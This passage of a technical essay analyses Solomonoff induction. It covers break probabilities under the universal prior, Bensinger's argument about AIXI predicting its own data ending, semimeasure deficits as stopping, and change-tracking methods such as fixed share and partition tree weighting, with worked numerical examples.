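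Hutter admits that this looks odd but doesn't think it absurd. Engineers expected major software failures on 1 January 2000, and solar eclipses fall on predictable dates. Some natural processes follow simple sequences, such as the doubling of cells in an early embryo or the Fibonacci numbers in the petals of some flowers. Numbers with short descriptions also turn up more often on the web. Hutter concedes that nothing exceptional happens on most simple dates. The values of M(0 | 1ⁿ) have a finite sum, so the jumps cannot be both large and frequent.

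This defence works best where the process itself depends on the count. The year 2000, for example, was a danger to software because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so a break triggered by that date can be explained without magic numbers. A thermometer's failure does not depend on the count. Round numbers are frequent on the web because people like to write them down, so their frequency is weak evidence about when instruments fail.

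Hutter's other reply is that we often don't know exactly when a sequence began. Nobody knows how many ravens ornithologists have seen, or how many times the sun has risen. A predictor then has to average over the possible counts. Suppose it considers 1,000 consecutive counts equally likely, one of them is 2^20, and a break there is 1,000 times as probable as at any of the others. The average is only about twice the ordinary level. If the count rises by one each day, 2^20 stays among the possible counts for 1,000 days, so a thousandfold jump on one day becomes a doubling that lasts nearly three years. But this doesn't help a predictor that has a complete log of the data, because the log's length gives the exact count.

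### A break at any later time

A break can be very improbable at each step and still fairly probable in the long run. To find the probability that a 0 will ever appear after n ones, we add up the probabilities of a first 0 after exactly n ones, after n+1 ones, and so on. Up to a constant factor, the result is

S(n) = 2^(−K(n)) + 2^(−K(n+1)) + 2^(−K(n+2)) + …

The sum over all numbers is at most 1, so the part of it that comes after step n must shrink towards zero as n grows. But it shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. To prove this, we start with a computable function f that falls steadily towards zero, as slowly as we like.

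1. For each whole number j, let N(j) be the first step at which f is below 2^(−j). A program can find N(j) by calculating f step by step, so describing N(j) takes only a constant number of bits more than describing j.
2. K(j) is at most 2 log₂ j plus a constant. The term for N(j) in the sum is therefore at least a fixed fraction of 1/j².
3. Until step N(j), that term is still part of S(n), so S(n) is also at least a fixed fraction of 1/j². But from step N(j−1) onwards, f is already below 2^(−(j−1)).

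Since 2^j grows much faster than j², the ratio of S(n) to f(n) grows without limit. Leike and Hutter (2015) reach the same conclusion in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* from the largest remaining term alone. They use the smallest complexity of any number from n onwards, which rises without limit but more slowly than any computable function that does so.

The slowness comes from enormous numbers with short descriptions. A tower of five 2s, each the exponent of the one below, has 19,729 digits. If the instruction to build a tower takes 20 bits, a tower of ten 2s can be described in about 27. When a thermometer has reported every minute for ten years, describing the number of readings typically takes about 31 bits. A break at the step given by the tower of ten 2s is therefore about 16 times as probable as a break at the thermometer's next reading, although no one could ever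 collect enough data to test for a break that late.

We can also roughly estimate S(n) for Laplace's sunrises. By Hutter's bound, leaving out constants, each term 2^(−K(k)) is at least 1/(k (log₂ k)²). From n onwards, these terms add up to about 0.69/log₂ n, or one in 30 after 1,826,213 sunrises. On the same basis, the probability of a break on the very next day could be as low as one in 790 million. If the omitted constants amount to 20 bits, both figures are about a million times too high, but their ratio is the same. To halve the one in 30, we would have to square the number of sunrises, which would take about nine billion years.

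### Confirming that the rule holds forever

S(n) tends to zero, however slowly, so the probability that no 0 will ever appear tends to one. The programs that print 1s forever keep their weight, while the others eventually fail to match the data, including those that print some 1s and then nothing more.

Under Laplace's uniform prior, the probability that the same rule always holds is zero. After n successes, the probability of k more is (n+1)/(n+k+1). After 1,826,213 sunrises, for example, the chance of at least one failure in roughly the next 5,000 years is 50%. As k grows, the probability of an unbroken run falls to zero, whatever n is. This happens because the uniform prior spreads its probability over infinitely many values of θ, the chance of success at each step, and leaves none for θ = 1 exactly. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

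The philosopher Karl Popper thought that universal laws should have probability zero. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) cites his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, where he argues that no evidence can then raise a law's probability, which rules out induction based on probability. The same paper points out that the law still gets probability zero under a standard "objective" prior, which favours values of θ near 0 and 1, because that prior is still a smooth density.

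A uniform prior can confirm the weaker claim that nearly all ravens are black. It can also confirm that all ravens are black if their number is finite, but only slowly. If there are N ravens and the first n observed are black, the probability that all are black is (n+1)/(N+1), which is only about 1% after 10,000 black ravens out of a million. Hutter objects that scientists believe such laws after seeing a tiny fraction of the cases.

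Another remedy is to give the law some probability from the start. *Resolving the induction problem* (2020) describes the statistician Harold Jeffreys's prior, which puts half its probability on θ = 1 and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining values. After n successes, the law then has probability (n+1)/(n+2), and a failure at the next step has probability 1/(n+2)². The table compares the three priors after Laplace's 1,826,213 sunrises. The figures for the universal prior are the rough lower bounds given earlier, without their constants.

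| Prior | No sunrise tomorrow | No sunrise on some future day |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's uniform prior | 1 in 1.8 million | certain |
| Half on "always" | 1 in 3.3 trillion | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Universal prior | at least 1 in 790 million | at least 1 in 30 |

The half-and-half prior gives the law the highest probability of continuing to hold because it includes so few alternatives. All of them are coins with a constant bias, and millions of sunrises count heavily against every coin that would fail at all often. The universal prior also includes breaks timed for later, which the same sunrises don't count against. The universal prior's advantage is that it doesn't favour one special value of θ by hand. Rathmanner and Hutter ask why only θ = 1 should get its own share of the probability, since "exactly half" or 1/π might also be the true value. No prior can give positive probability to every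 real number between 0 and 1, but the universal prior gives some to every computable one. It can also confirm a law such as "all ravens are black" without assuming that the observations are independent.

A favourable observation can make a law less probable, even if the law is confirmed in the long run. Leike and Hutter give an example with three main hypotheses. The first, with a weight of 1/2, is that we will see only things that are neither black nor ravens. The second, with a weight of 1/4, is that we will see only black ravens. The third, with a weight slightly below 1/4, is that we will see one black raven and then only ravens of other colours. At first, "all ravens are black" has a probability of about 75%. Seeing a black raven rules out the first hypothesis and leaves the other two about equally probable, so the probability that all ravens are black falls to about 50%.

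This example needs a specially built machine, but Leike and Hutter also prove a general result. On any computable stream that obeys the law, the unnormalised universal prior's probability for the law decreases infinitely often. This happens because some programs stop producing output. They never print a counterexample, so they count in favour of the law until the next symbol eliminates them. With normalisation, such decreases occur only finitely many times.

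### When the history is complicated

A row of 1s is a poor model of what a camera or microphone records. Hutter has a version of the single-step result for any binary stream. Let x be the first n symbols of the stream. Leaving out constant factors, the probability that M gave at step n to the other symbol, the one that did not come, satisfies

2^(−K(n)) ≤ M(other symbol | first n−1 symbols) ≤ 2^(2Km(x) − K(n)).

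To apply this to a possible break, we take x to be the history plus the symbol the old rule would produce next. The other symbol is then the break.

For the lower bound, we can take any program that prints the history and add code that runs it for n−1 symbols and then prints the other symbol. This adds K(n) bits plus a constant, so every program in the denominator of the ratio has a counterpart in the numerator, with its weight reduced by the same factor. None of this depends on what the history contains, so the lower bound is the same for ten years of video as for an equally long row of 1s.

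The upper bound is harder, because we can no longer find the break by looking for the first 0. We have to run a program that breaks the rule alongside one that follows it and count the symbols until their outputs differ. Describing n this way requires including the second program, which takes Km(x) bits. The programs that break the rule can therefore have a total weight of up to 2^(Km(x) − K(n)). To get the conditional probability, we divide by the probability of the history, which may be as low as 2^(−Km(x)), so the bound becomes 2^(2Km(x) − K(n)).

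Suppose K(n) is 25 bits and Km(x) is 10. If we ignore the constants, the probability of a break is at least 2^(−25), or one in 34 million, and at most 2^(−5), or one in 32. Even for a rule this simple, the bounds are a factor of a million apart. If Km(x) is 1,000,000 instead, the lower bound is still one in 34 million, but the upper bound is 2^(1,999,975), which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

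The upper bound is informative only if K(n) is more than twice Km(x). For a 100-bit rule, K(n) must exceed 200 bits, which by Hutter's bound requires a stream of at least about 10^55 symbols. A sensor that had sent a billion symbols a second since the Big Bang would have sent fewer than 10^27 by now.

Noise loosens the upper bound further. If each of a thermometer's 5.3 million readings contains one random bit, Km(x) is at least about 5.3 million after ten years, while K(n) is still about 31. Each further reading adds about two more bits to the exponent of the bound. No bound of this form could be small for the random bits, because the symbol that did not occur had a probability of one half. To bound the probability of a break in noisy data, we would need a limit on the combined weight of all the hypotheses in which the source changes at step n, and Hutter's inequality doesn't provide one.

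That combined weight still has a lower bound. A hypothesis that adds a break at step n to the correct description of the thermometer and its noise keeps its prior odds of at least 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, until that step. But many other hypotheses also predict a break at that step, so the figure for this one doesn't give an upper bound on the combined weight.

Hutter gives much better single-step bounds for sources whose symbols are independent and always have the same probabilities. The expected error at step n is then at most proportional to K(θ)/n, where θ is the parameter of the source. But these bounds apply to a predictor that considers only sources of this kind, and so rules out breaks in advance.

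The probability of a break at the next step is never zero and, apart from constants, never below 2^(−K(n)), but the mathematics does not show that it is small at the step we care about. If a million-bit program prints the stream, the bound on total error over all time is about 693,000 units. That is enough to allow a 1% probability of a break at each of 69 million steps, which would take about 130 years at one step per minute. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) implies that the theory can already claim success for induction, though not for agents that act. That seems too strong for a break at the next step in a rich sensory stream.

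## Blank readings, a special symbol, and a stream that stops

When a thermometer fails, its readings may go missing. A predictor's probabilities then depend on how the gap appears in the data. Suppose the thermometer sends one number a minute by radio. After the sensor fails, the radio may keep sending 0, which it also sends on freezing days. It may instead send an error code that has never appeared before, or send nothing.

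### What the predictor can learn from each

An endless row of 0s is an ordinary break, and each further 0 is an observation that can shift the odds. Suppose that under one hypothesis the 0s never end, and under another normal readings have an even chance of returning after each 0. Each further 0 then shifts the odds by one bit towards a permanent failure. If that hypothesis starts 40 bits behind, the two are level after 40 minutes, and after an hour the odds are about a million to one in favour of a permanent failure. Earlier data can also affect the prediction. If the log contains many runs of 0s from cold nights, all of which ended, most programs that fit those runs predict that this one will end as well.

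An error code that no real reading uses cannot be mistaken for a reading from a cold night. In a stream of 0s and 1s, we can write the code as a 2 if the machine's alphabet includes a 2 from the start. The first 2 eliminates every program that predicted a 0 or a 1 at that step, including those that never print a 2. After that, the predictor learns from the 2s as it would from any other symbol, and from normal readings if they return.

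If the radio falls silent, no symbol arrives and the predictor never reaches the next step, because Solomonoff induction advances one symbol at a time and has no clock. A person watching the display would notice after two minutes that a reading was overdue, but the predictor receives only the readings. Engineers can work around this with a time-out that inserts a 2 whenever a minute passes without a reading, so the predictor receives an error code instead of nothing.

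*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) makes a similar translation mathematically, by adding a symbol from outside a semimeasure's alphabet. The new symbol gets the missing probability at each step and, once it has appeared, repeats forever with certainty. All other symbols keep their probabilities, so the result is an ordinary probability measure. In the toy example, the missing probability is 1/145, so the new symbol would have a probability of 1/145. The translation doesn't change any probabilities before the failure, but it adds observations after the failure, where a stopped stream has none.

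### Bensinger's argument from length

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that Solomonoff induction will never assign a high probability to its data ending. In the post, Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, and a critic who makes arguments from both the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bensinger discuss what a robot running something like AIXI would predict before dropping an anvil on itself or jumping off a cliff.

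Xia proposes adding a third symbol, 2, to the alphabet and treating it as death. The critic replies that the label changes nothing, because the predictor would go on to expect 0s and 1s after the 2. Xia then suggests deleting every hypothesis in which anything but a 2 follows a 2. At that point, Xia says, we might as well add programs that halt, since they do the same job. The critic answers both proposals with an argument about length:

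1. A machine that can print 0, print 1 or halt is more complicated than a machine that can only print 0 or 1.
2. For any history of 0s and 1s, the shortest program will therefore not be one with a special halting rule that the history has never used.
3. A program that prints the history and then 2s forever has the same handicap. Some program that prints the history and then more of the same is always shorter.
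4. Shorter programs have more weight, and a robot that has never experienced the destruction of its body has no data linking that event to a 2.
5. After seeing only 0s and 1s, the predictor will therefore never strongly expect a 2 or a halt.

Xia offers a counterexample. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of the leading hypotheses should be that the stream continues with 2 and then 0s forever. The critic replies that going from 2 to 0 is too mild a change, and that for a predictor that has seen only numbers, the end of the stream is more like the word PINEAPPLE turning up after 6, 4, 2. Xia answers that the 0s are enough, because endless 0s are already a null output, and that some deaths might follow from a pattern in the same way.

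The critic then argues that by the time the robot reaches the cliff, its history of observations and rewards is complicated and looks nothing like a countdown. Every run of 0s has eventually given way to a 1, and every punishment has ended. The simplest program that reproduces this history is very unlikely to print 0s forever after the jump. *The Problem with AIXI* compares the robot to a person whose toaster has burned and cut them in implausible ways all morning. That person would hardly conclude that the universe will end the next time they try to make toast.

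### What it costs to stop

The argument's first premise is about the complexity of the machine, but M is defined with one fixed universal machine and depends on the lengths of the programs that run on it. Some of those programs already stop, so we need to know how many extra bits a program needs to stop when it would otherwise continue.

Let x be any history of n symbols, and let p be the shortest program whose output begins with x, so that p is Km(x) bits long. We can turn p into a program that stops in three steps:

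1. Write a fixed piece of code, c bits long, that runs two programs one after the other.
2. Add the shortest self-delimiting program for the number n, which takes K(n) bits. The code runs this program first and stores the result.
3. Add p. The code runs p, counts the symbols that p prints, and halts after the nth.

The whole program is Km(x) + K(n) + c bits long, so stopping after x requires at most K(n) + c bits more than the shortest program for x. *Program Size Complexity for Possibly Infinite Computations* (Becher, Figueira and colleagues, 2004) uses the same construction to compare different measures of complexity.

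For a million steps, Hutter's bound puts K(n) at about 29 bits, whatever happened during those steps. If the history is a row of 1s, the continuing program may be only a few bits long and the stopping program 29 bits longer. If the history is a million coin flips, the two programs are about 1,000,000 and 1,000,029 bits long. Leaving out the constant c, the odds against the stop are about 540 million to one in both cases.

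The same construction applies to every other program that prints x, so the deficit after x is at least 2^(−K(n)−c), the same kind of lower bound as for a wrong symbol.

An error code takes about as many bits to specify as a halt, because the program only has to print 2s instead of halting. PINEAPPLE takes another 45 bits on top of the 29 for the date, at five bits for each of its nine letters. A halt at a stated step is therefore about 35 trillion times as probable as PINEAPPLE at the same step, so the comparison in the dialogue makes the end of a stream look much less probable than it is under the theory.

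These figures also weaken the critic's reply about complicated histories. Years of tangled memories make every program that reproduces them long, but they add the same number of bits to the programs that stop as to the programs that continue. The reply is still right about ordinary blanks. If a thousand runs of 0s have ended, a program that makes the next run permanent must contain an exception to a well-supported rule. A complicated history also lacks the steady downward trend that allowed the countdown's end to be specified in so few bits, so the stopping program must contain the step number or some other way to determine when to stop.

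The argument's conclusion is therefore roughly right for a timed break. A chance of one in 540 million is not a strong expectation, and the omitted constant may make it much smaller. As with any timed break, accurate predictions beforehand do not change these odds.

### Stops that follow from a rule

As with other breaks, a program that stops on a trigger can be shorter than one that stops at a specified step. Suppose a program halts when the voltage of the thermometer's battery falls below an 8-bit threshold. If the code for watching the voltage is no longer than the code for counting symbols, this program is 21 bits shorter than one that specifies a stop at the millionth step. At that step, it has about two million times the weight of the other program.

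Solomonoff induction can even give a stop more weight than a continuation. For example, a stream might list cards as someone draws them from a shuffled pack of 52. Under one hypothesis each card goes back into the pack after it is drawn, and under another it stays out. If the first 52 cards are all different, the data favour the second hypothesis by a factor of about 2^71. Even if the instruction to remove each card adds 30 bits to the program, the second hypothesis is still about 41 bits ahead. But that program's pack is empty after 52 draws, so it has no card left to print and its output stops.

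A program that continues needs an additional instruction, such as one to reshuffle the pack and start again. If that takes 10 bits, the odds favor stopping over reshuffling by 1,024 to 1, and the deficit is about 99.9%. Nearly all the weight is now on programs that print nothing more, even though the stream has never stopped before. The history is also complicated, since the order of the cards takes about 226 bits to describe. Xia's countdown gives way to 0s for a similar reason. Both processes run out of something, and the programs that describe them don't have to specify when that happens.

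This contradicts the third premise, that a shorter program always continues, and the word "never" in the conclusion. The premise about evidence still holds. Two programs that agree on all 52 cards and differ only in what they do with an empty pack keep their prior odds however many cards the predictor sees. The 10 bits that favour the stop come from the machine's instruction set. If the machine's built-in "draw" command reshuffled an empty pack, stopping would need the extra instruction and the odds would reverse. If the command returned a blank instead, the shortest program would print blanks forever.

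The robot at the cliff is in a similar position. If its best hypothesis models its camera as a physical object, making the fall trigger a change in the data adds little complexity. But nothing in its past data shows whether the data would then stop, go blank or continue in some other way. In the toaster comparison, a faulty toaster is a simpler explanation for the burns and cuts, so they don't support a hypothesis that also predicts the end of the universe.

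### Programs that halt and programs that fall silent

The deficit comes from programs that halt and programs that run forever without printing another symbol. The second kind can be much shorter than any program that halts at the same point.

Becher and colleagues study H∞(x), the length of the shortest program that prints exactly x, whether or not it halts. Up to constants, H∞(x) is at least Km(x), which also allows programs that keep printing after x, and at most K(x), which requires the program to halt. The coin flips produce a given program of H∞(x) bits with probability 2^(−H∞(x)), so M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1) is at least that large.

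One of Becher and colleagues' examples shows how a short program can write its last symbol very late. The program runs every Turing machine with n states in parallel. Whenever one halts with a longer row of 1s than any before it, the program extends its own row to match. There are finitely many machines with n states, so the row eventually reaches its final length. Because of the halting problem, the program cannot determine that the row is complete, so it keeps running.

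They also prove that every computable stream has steps at which an unusually short program can print the stream so far and then fall silent. For any number n, we can match each of the 2^n steps from 2^n up to 2^(n+1) with a different string of n bits. Suppose a program prints the stream as far as step 2^n, then goes through the strings in turn, printing one symbol of the stream for each. Before moving on to the next string, it searches for a program of fewer than n bits that prints the current string and halts. There are fewer than 2^n programs that short, so at least one string has no such program. When the program reaches such a string, its search never ends and it prints nothing more.

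This program needs only the number n, the rule for the stream and some fixed code, so its length is K(n) plus a constant that depends on the stream. A program that halts at the same step needs at least about n bits, because we can work out from the step number which string blocked the search, and that string takes at least n bits to describe.

For a computable stream, Hutter's upper bound limits the combined probability of all the programs that print a wrong symbol at the same step to about 2^(−K(step number)). K(step number) is at least about n, so once n is large enough to outweigh the constants, which the table leaves out, the stream is more likely to stop at such a step than to continue with a wrong symbol.

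| A step somewhere between | Bits for silence at that step | Bits for a halt or wrong symbol at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 2^20 and 2^21 | 9 | at least 20 |
| 2^64 and 2^65 | 11 | at least 64 |
| 2^128 and 2^129 | 13 | at least 128 |

If the constants come to 100 bits, they cancel the difference in the first two rows. The third row still favours silence, but no instrument could produce a stream of 2^128 symbols. The billion-a-second sensor from the previous section would have reached only about step 2^90. The theorem therefore shows that silence can be the most likely kind of failure at some steps, but not that any of those steps fall within a stream of realistic length.

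No one could use these steps to predict a failure either. A program that calculated the silent step from n would describe that step in about K(n) bits, which contradicts the lower bound of about n. H∞ is also harder to approximate than K. We can find better and better upper bounds on K(x) by running all programs and waiting for shorter ones to print x and halt. This method doesn't work for H∞, because a program that has printed exactly x without halting may still print another symbol. Becher and colleagues prove that no computable series of falling estimates converges to H∞ for every string. The silent programs in the proof also have little in common with a broken thermometer, because they stop printing while they search for something that doesn't exist.

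Silent programs avoid one objection to treating a halt as a prediction of death. According to a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, a halting program predicts the end of everything, including the agent, instead of describing a world without the agent. A program that keeps running silently can describe such a world. For example, it can continue to simulate a laboratory where the robot lies broken and no camera is left to supply a symbol.

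The difference between halting and silence also limits the translation into an error code. We can convert a program that halts by adding a fixed piece of code that prints 2s as soon as the original program halts. No such code can convert all the silent programs correctly, because it would have to detect that no more symbols are coming. At the silent step between 2^128 and 2^129, silence takes about 13 bits, while a 2 takes at least about 128. Martin and colleagues' translation gives the new symbol the whole deficit, including the share from silent programs. A universal prior over 0, 1 and 2 gives the 2 far less probability at such steps, because a program has to print it. A time-out would convert the silent programs, but it would also insert 2s for programs that are merely slow.

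### What normalisation does

Normalisation sets the probability of a stop to zero. In the card example, it discards the 99.9% of the weight held by programs that stop when the pack is empty, and gives all the probability to programs that continue. If only the reshuffling hypothesis continues, the normalised predictor gives each of the 52 cards a probability of about 1.9%, as if a reshuffle were certain.

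These probabilities are sensible if we read them as conditional on another card arriving. Normalisation makes that assumption one step at a time, so a program that will stop later still influences the predictions until it stops. Leike and Hutter's alternative begins by removing programs with finite output, which assumes that the stream will never stop. Under that alternative, the empty-pack hypothesis would never have competed with the reshuffling hypothesis.

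Normalisation does not rule out an error code. If the program favoured 1,024 to 1 prints 2s when the pack is empty, the normalised predictor gives a 2 a probability of about 99.9%. It therefore treats an empty pack as almost certain or impossible, depending on whether someone has assigned it a symbol.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes two ways to keep the deficit, one of which treats a stop as a possible outcome. Every semimeasure that gives the empty string probability one then corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite strings, and the probability that the string ends exactly at x is the deficit at x, M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1). This correspondence is the mathematical basis for interpreting the deficit as the chance that the world ends, an interpretation that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also mentions.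 *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* also obtains a proper distribution by including finite outputs.

The other way is to treat the deficit as ignorance. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation, so the predictor has a range of probabilities for each symbol. In the toy example where a 1 had 128/145, a 0 had 16/145 and 1/145 was missing, the probability of a 1 lies between 128/145 and 129/145. For the cards, the range is almost useless, because any particular card could have a probability anywhere from nearly zero to above 99.9%. On this view, a program that stops has merely failed to make a prediction, even if it stopped because it correctly modelled an empty pack.

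### Why a stop teaches the predictor nothing

Whichever interpretation we choose, the predictor cannot learn that the stream has stopped, because only a new symbol can change the weights. A year after the last reading, every hypothesis has the same weight it had after one minute. The predictor still includes the programs that wrongly predicted another reading, and it gives no more weight to those that correctly predicted the stop.

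Data can be evidence against a stop, however, because each new symbol eliminates every program that printed the history so far and then halted or fell silent. If symbol 1,000,001 arrives, it refutes the hypothesis that the stream stops at step one million. If it doesn't arrive, there is no observation to confirm that hypothesis.

The predictor can still learn from a partial failure of its input. Suppose ten thermometers report to one log, which adds a row every minute, and one thermometer fails. Its column stays blank while the other nine keep filling, so the predictor receives a new blank every minute and can learn which voltages precede such failures. If the log itself stops, it adds no more rows, so the predictor doesn't receive even a blank.

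## How quickly the predictor recovers when the source changes

If the data continue after a sudden change, the predictor recovers once the hypotheses that allowed for the change have more weight than those that did not. This can take one symbol or thousands.

### A source that changes is still one source

The limit on M's total error applies even when the source changes, as long as the whole process is computable. Suppose a coin comes up 1 with probability 0.9 for 5,000 flips and with probability 0.1 from then on. K(μ) then includes the bits needed to specify the two probabilities and the time of the change. If these take 40 bits, the limit on total error over all flips, including those just after the change, is 27.7, leaving out the constant.

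The loss on each symbol, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave it. By dominance, M's total loss exceeds μ's by at most K(μ) bits plus a constant. The K(μ) bits specify the old rule, the date of the break and the change of rule. If M has already learned the old rule when the break comes, the remaining excess loss comes from the unexpected timing and from learning the new rule.

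*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives an example in which nearly all the loss comes from the timing of the change. The stream is n zeros followed by 1s forever. M loses about K(n) bits on the first 1, just as it does on a 0 after n ones. It then recovers almost at once, with almost no loss on the rest of the stream, because a single program that continues with 1s forever already has a fixed fraction of the remaining weight.

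Recovery takes longer for the coin, because a single 0 is weak evidence that a 0.9 coin has changed. After the change, each flip favors "0.1 from now on" over "still 0.9" by an average of 2.5 bits. If the hypothesis with the correct change starts 30 bits behind, the two become equally probable after about 12 flips. With 50,000 flips before the change instead of 5,000, the date of the change would typically take about 4 more bits to describe, which would delay recovery by only two flips.

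A predictor that considers only coins with a fixed bias recovers far more slowly. Suppose it has two hypotheses, a 0.9 coin and a 0.1 coin. After 5,000 flips of the 0.9 coin, the 0.1 hypothesis is about 12,700 bits behind, and it needs roughly 5,000 flips of the 0.1 coin to catch up. M avoids this delay because the first 5,000 flips do not count against the hypothesis "0.9 until flip 5,000, then 0.1".

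### Bounds on the errors still to come

The total bound does not take account of what the predictor has already seen. Hutter gives another bound for the errors that remain after the first n symbols:

expected errors after step n ≤ [K(μ | past) + K(n)] ln 2, plus a constant.

K(μ | past) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it receives the first n symbols as input. The more the past reveals about the source, the smaller this term becomes. Chernov and colleagues prove the bound by constructing a special predictor for each n:

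1. For the first n symbols, this predictor uses M's own probabilities. From then on it averages over all hypotheses and gives each hypothesis ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν | past)), so hypotheses that are easy to describe from the data so far count for more.
2. A program can approximate the predictor from below, and the only extra information it needs is n. The predictor's complexity is therefore at most K(n) plus a constant.
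3. By dominance, M gives every string at least about 2^(−K(n)) times the probability that this predictor gives it. The predictor in turn gives any continuation at least 2^(−K(μ | past)) times its probability under μ. From step n onwards, M therefore costs at most K(μ | past) + K(n) bits more than μ, apart from a constant.

Hutter illustrates the bound with a stream that repeats a single image, whose description takes a million bits. The total bound allows about 693,000 units of error, even though anyone who had seen the image a few times would expect it again. After the first image, the new bound allows only a constant amount of further error, because K(1) is a small constant and so is K(μ | past), now that the past contains the whole image. If each image counts as one symbol, the first image adds at most 2 units, the maximum squared Hellinger distance at any one step.

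Suppose a camera shows one image for 5.3 million frames and then switches permanently to another, equally complex one. Before the switch, K(μ | past) still includes the second image, so the bound exceeds 693,000. One frame after the switch, the past contains both images and the time of the switch, so K(μ | past) falls to a constant. The bound is then about 31 ln 2, or 21 units, leaving out the constants. This makes it a fairly good guarantee of recovery, although it is useless as a guarantee against error at the switch itself.

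The K(n) term can't be dropped, even though it tends to grow with the record and a longer record ought to help. In the stream of n zeros followed by 1s, a program that receives exactly n zeros can compute the switch time by counting them, so K(μ | past) is a small constant just before the switch. But M's log loss on the next symbol is still about K(n) bits, because M also makes a prediction at every earlier length, and nothing in the zeros marks n as the length where the switch occurs.

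Chernov and colleagues therefore define a stricter measure, K∗(μ | past). The program must decide for itself when it has read enough of the past, and its answer must stay the same however the past continues. It can no longer use the length of the record as a hidden message. With this measure, the bound becomes

expected errors after step n ≤ [K∗(μ | past) + K(d)] ln 2, plus a constant,

where d is the randomness deficiency, the base-2 logarithm of M(past)/μ(past), rounded up to a whole number. It is large when M fitted the past much better than the true source did. For a typical random stream from μ, the K(d) term stays below a fixed limit, however long the record becomes.

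The new bound can be substantially tighter than the first. Suppose a stream repeats a block of n zeros followed by a single 1, where n is a typical number near a million. After one block, the first bound still has a K(n) term of about 29 bits. In the new bound, K∗ is a constant because a program can read the zeros until it reaches the 1. The deficiency is about −29, and describing that number takes about 9 bits.

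A large deficiency means the past data were misleading. If a fair coin produces n zeros in a row, M becomes nearly certain of another zero, and its expected log loss on the next flip is about K(n)/2 bits higher than under the true source. A run of 1,000 zeros has probability 2^-1000, so it hardly affects the expected total loss.

### Methods designed for changing sources

Because M is uncomputable, people who work with changing data use simpler methods. These have exact costs per change, which also tell us something about M. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share method, from *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998), starts with a list of N predictors, called experts:

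1. Give each expert a weight of 1/N.
2. Predict the next symbol with the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.
3. When the symbol arrives, multiply each expert's weight by the probability it gave that symbol, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Take a small fraction α of each expert's weight, divide it equally among the other experts, and return to step 2.

Without step 4, this would be ordinary Bayesian averaging, and an expert that had predicted badly for 5,000 steps would need thousands more to recover. Sharing keeps every expert's weight from falling much below α/(N − 1), so an expert that suddenly starts predicting well can regain weight quickly.

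The method is equivalent to a Bayesian average over all sequences of experts, with a probability α of switching at each step. A sequence of n steps with k switches has a prior probability of

(1/N) · (α/(N − 1))^k · (1 − α)^(n − 1 − k).

The method's loss exceeds the loss of that sequence of experts by at most the negative base-2 logarithm of this number. Each switch adds log₂((N − 1)/α) bits to this bound, and each step without a switch adds about 1.44α bits.

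Fixed share works well only if the list already includes a good expert for the new rule. Frans Willems's 1996 method for coin-like sources instead estimates a new bias in each segment. It uses the KT estimator, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov. After m symbols, this estimator gives the next symbol a probability of (number of 1s + ½)/(m + 1) of being a 1. According to *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012), its total log loss over m symbols is at most ½ log₂ m + 1 bits more than that of the best fixed bias.

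Willems handled unknown change dates by averaging over every way of cutting the stream into segments. A stream of n symbols has 2^(n−1) such divisions, but a program can combine them by keeping one running total for each possible start of the current segment. The work still grows with the square of n. If the prior gives all dates about equal weight, each change adds to the total loss about log₂ n bits for the date and up to ½ log₂ m + 1 bits for learning the new bias over the following m symbols. Later methods, including Gil Shamir and Neri Merhav's from 1999, reduce the work by considering only some of the divisions.

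Veness and colleagues' own method, partition tree weighting, considers only cuts at midpoints. For a stream of 2^d symbols, it gives a probability of one half to no change at all and one half to a cut exactly in the middle. It then treats each half in the same way, down to single symbols. This gives the formula

PTW_d(x) = ½ · KT(x) + ½ · PTW_(d−1)(first half of x) · PTW_(d−1)(second half of x).

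A stream of 32 symbols has 458,330 divisions of this kind, but the formula combines them without listing them. For a stream of n symbols, the computation time is proportional to n log n and the memory to log n. The method can place a change anywhere by cutting the stream repeatedly, but it then has to estimate the bias afresh in each piece. The upper bound on its loss per segment is therefore of order (log n)² bits.

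### Ten thousand flips with one change

We can apply these methods to 10,000 flips of the coin that changes after flip 5,000. To keep the figures exact, we assume that the first half contains 4,500 ones and the second half 500. Encoding the flips with the true probabilities takes an average of 0.469 bits per flip, or 4,690 bits in total.

The data contain 5,000 ones and 5,000 zeros, so no fixed bias can bring the total log loss below 10,000 bits. The KT estimator, which assumes a single fixed coin, has a log loss of 10,007 bits. About 2,350 of those come from the first half and about 7,650 from the second, because the old flips keep its estimate too high, and the estimate falls to 50% only at the very end.

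A description with two coins has to specify the step at which the coins switch, which takes 13.3 bits if all 10,000 steps are equally likely. Learning each coin's bias adds at most 7.1 bits, so the total is at most about 28 bits more than encoding the data with the true probabilities would take.

For fixed share, suppose the experts are 99 coins with biases of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, and α is 1/10,000. The two choices of expert add 6.6 bits each, the switch adds 13.3 bits and the steps without a switch add 1.4 bits, so the total is again 28 bits.

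Partition tree weighting uses a tree for 16,384 symbols, the next power of two. To place a boundary after step 5,000, it needs 11 cuts, which leave 12 pieces. Each of the 23 decisions whether to cut adds one bit to the loss, and estimating the bias in all 12 pieces adds up to 56 more. If the coin had changed after step 8,192, the middle of the tree, one cut would have been enough and the method would have lost fewer than 17 bits. Like M, the method loses fewer bits when the change comes at certain steps, but here a shortcut in the calculation determines which steps those are.

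| Predictor | Total cost in bits | Excess over the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed coin, bias learned | 10,007 | 5,317 |
| Two coins, date described | at most 4,718 | 28 |
| Fixed share with 99 coins | at most 4,718 | 28 |
| Partition tree weighting | at most 4,769 | 79 |

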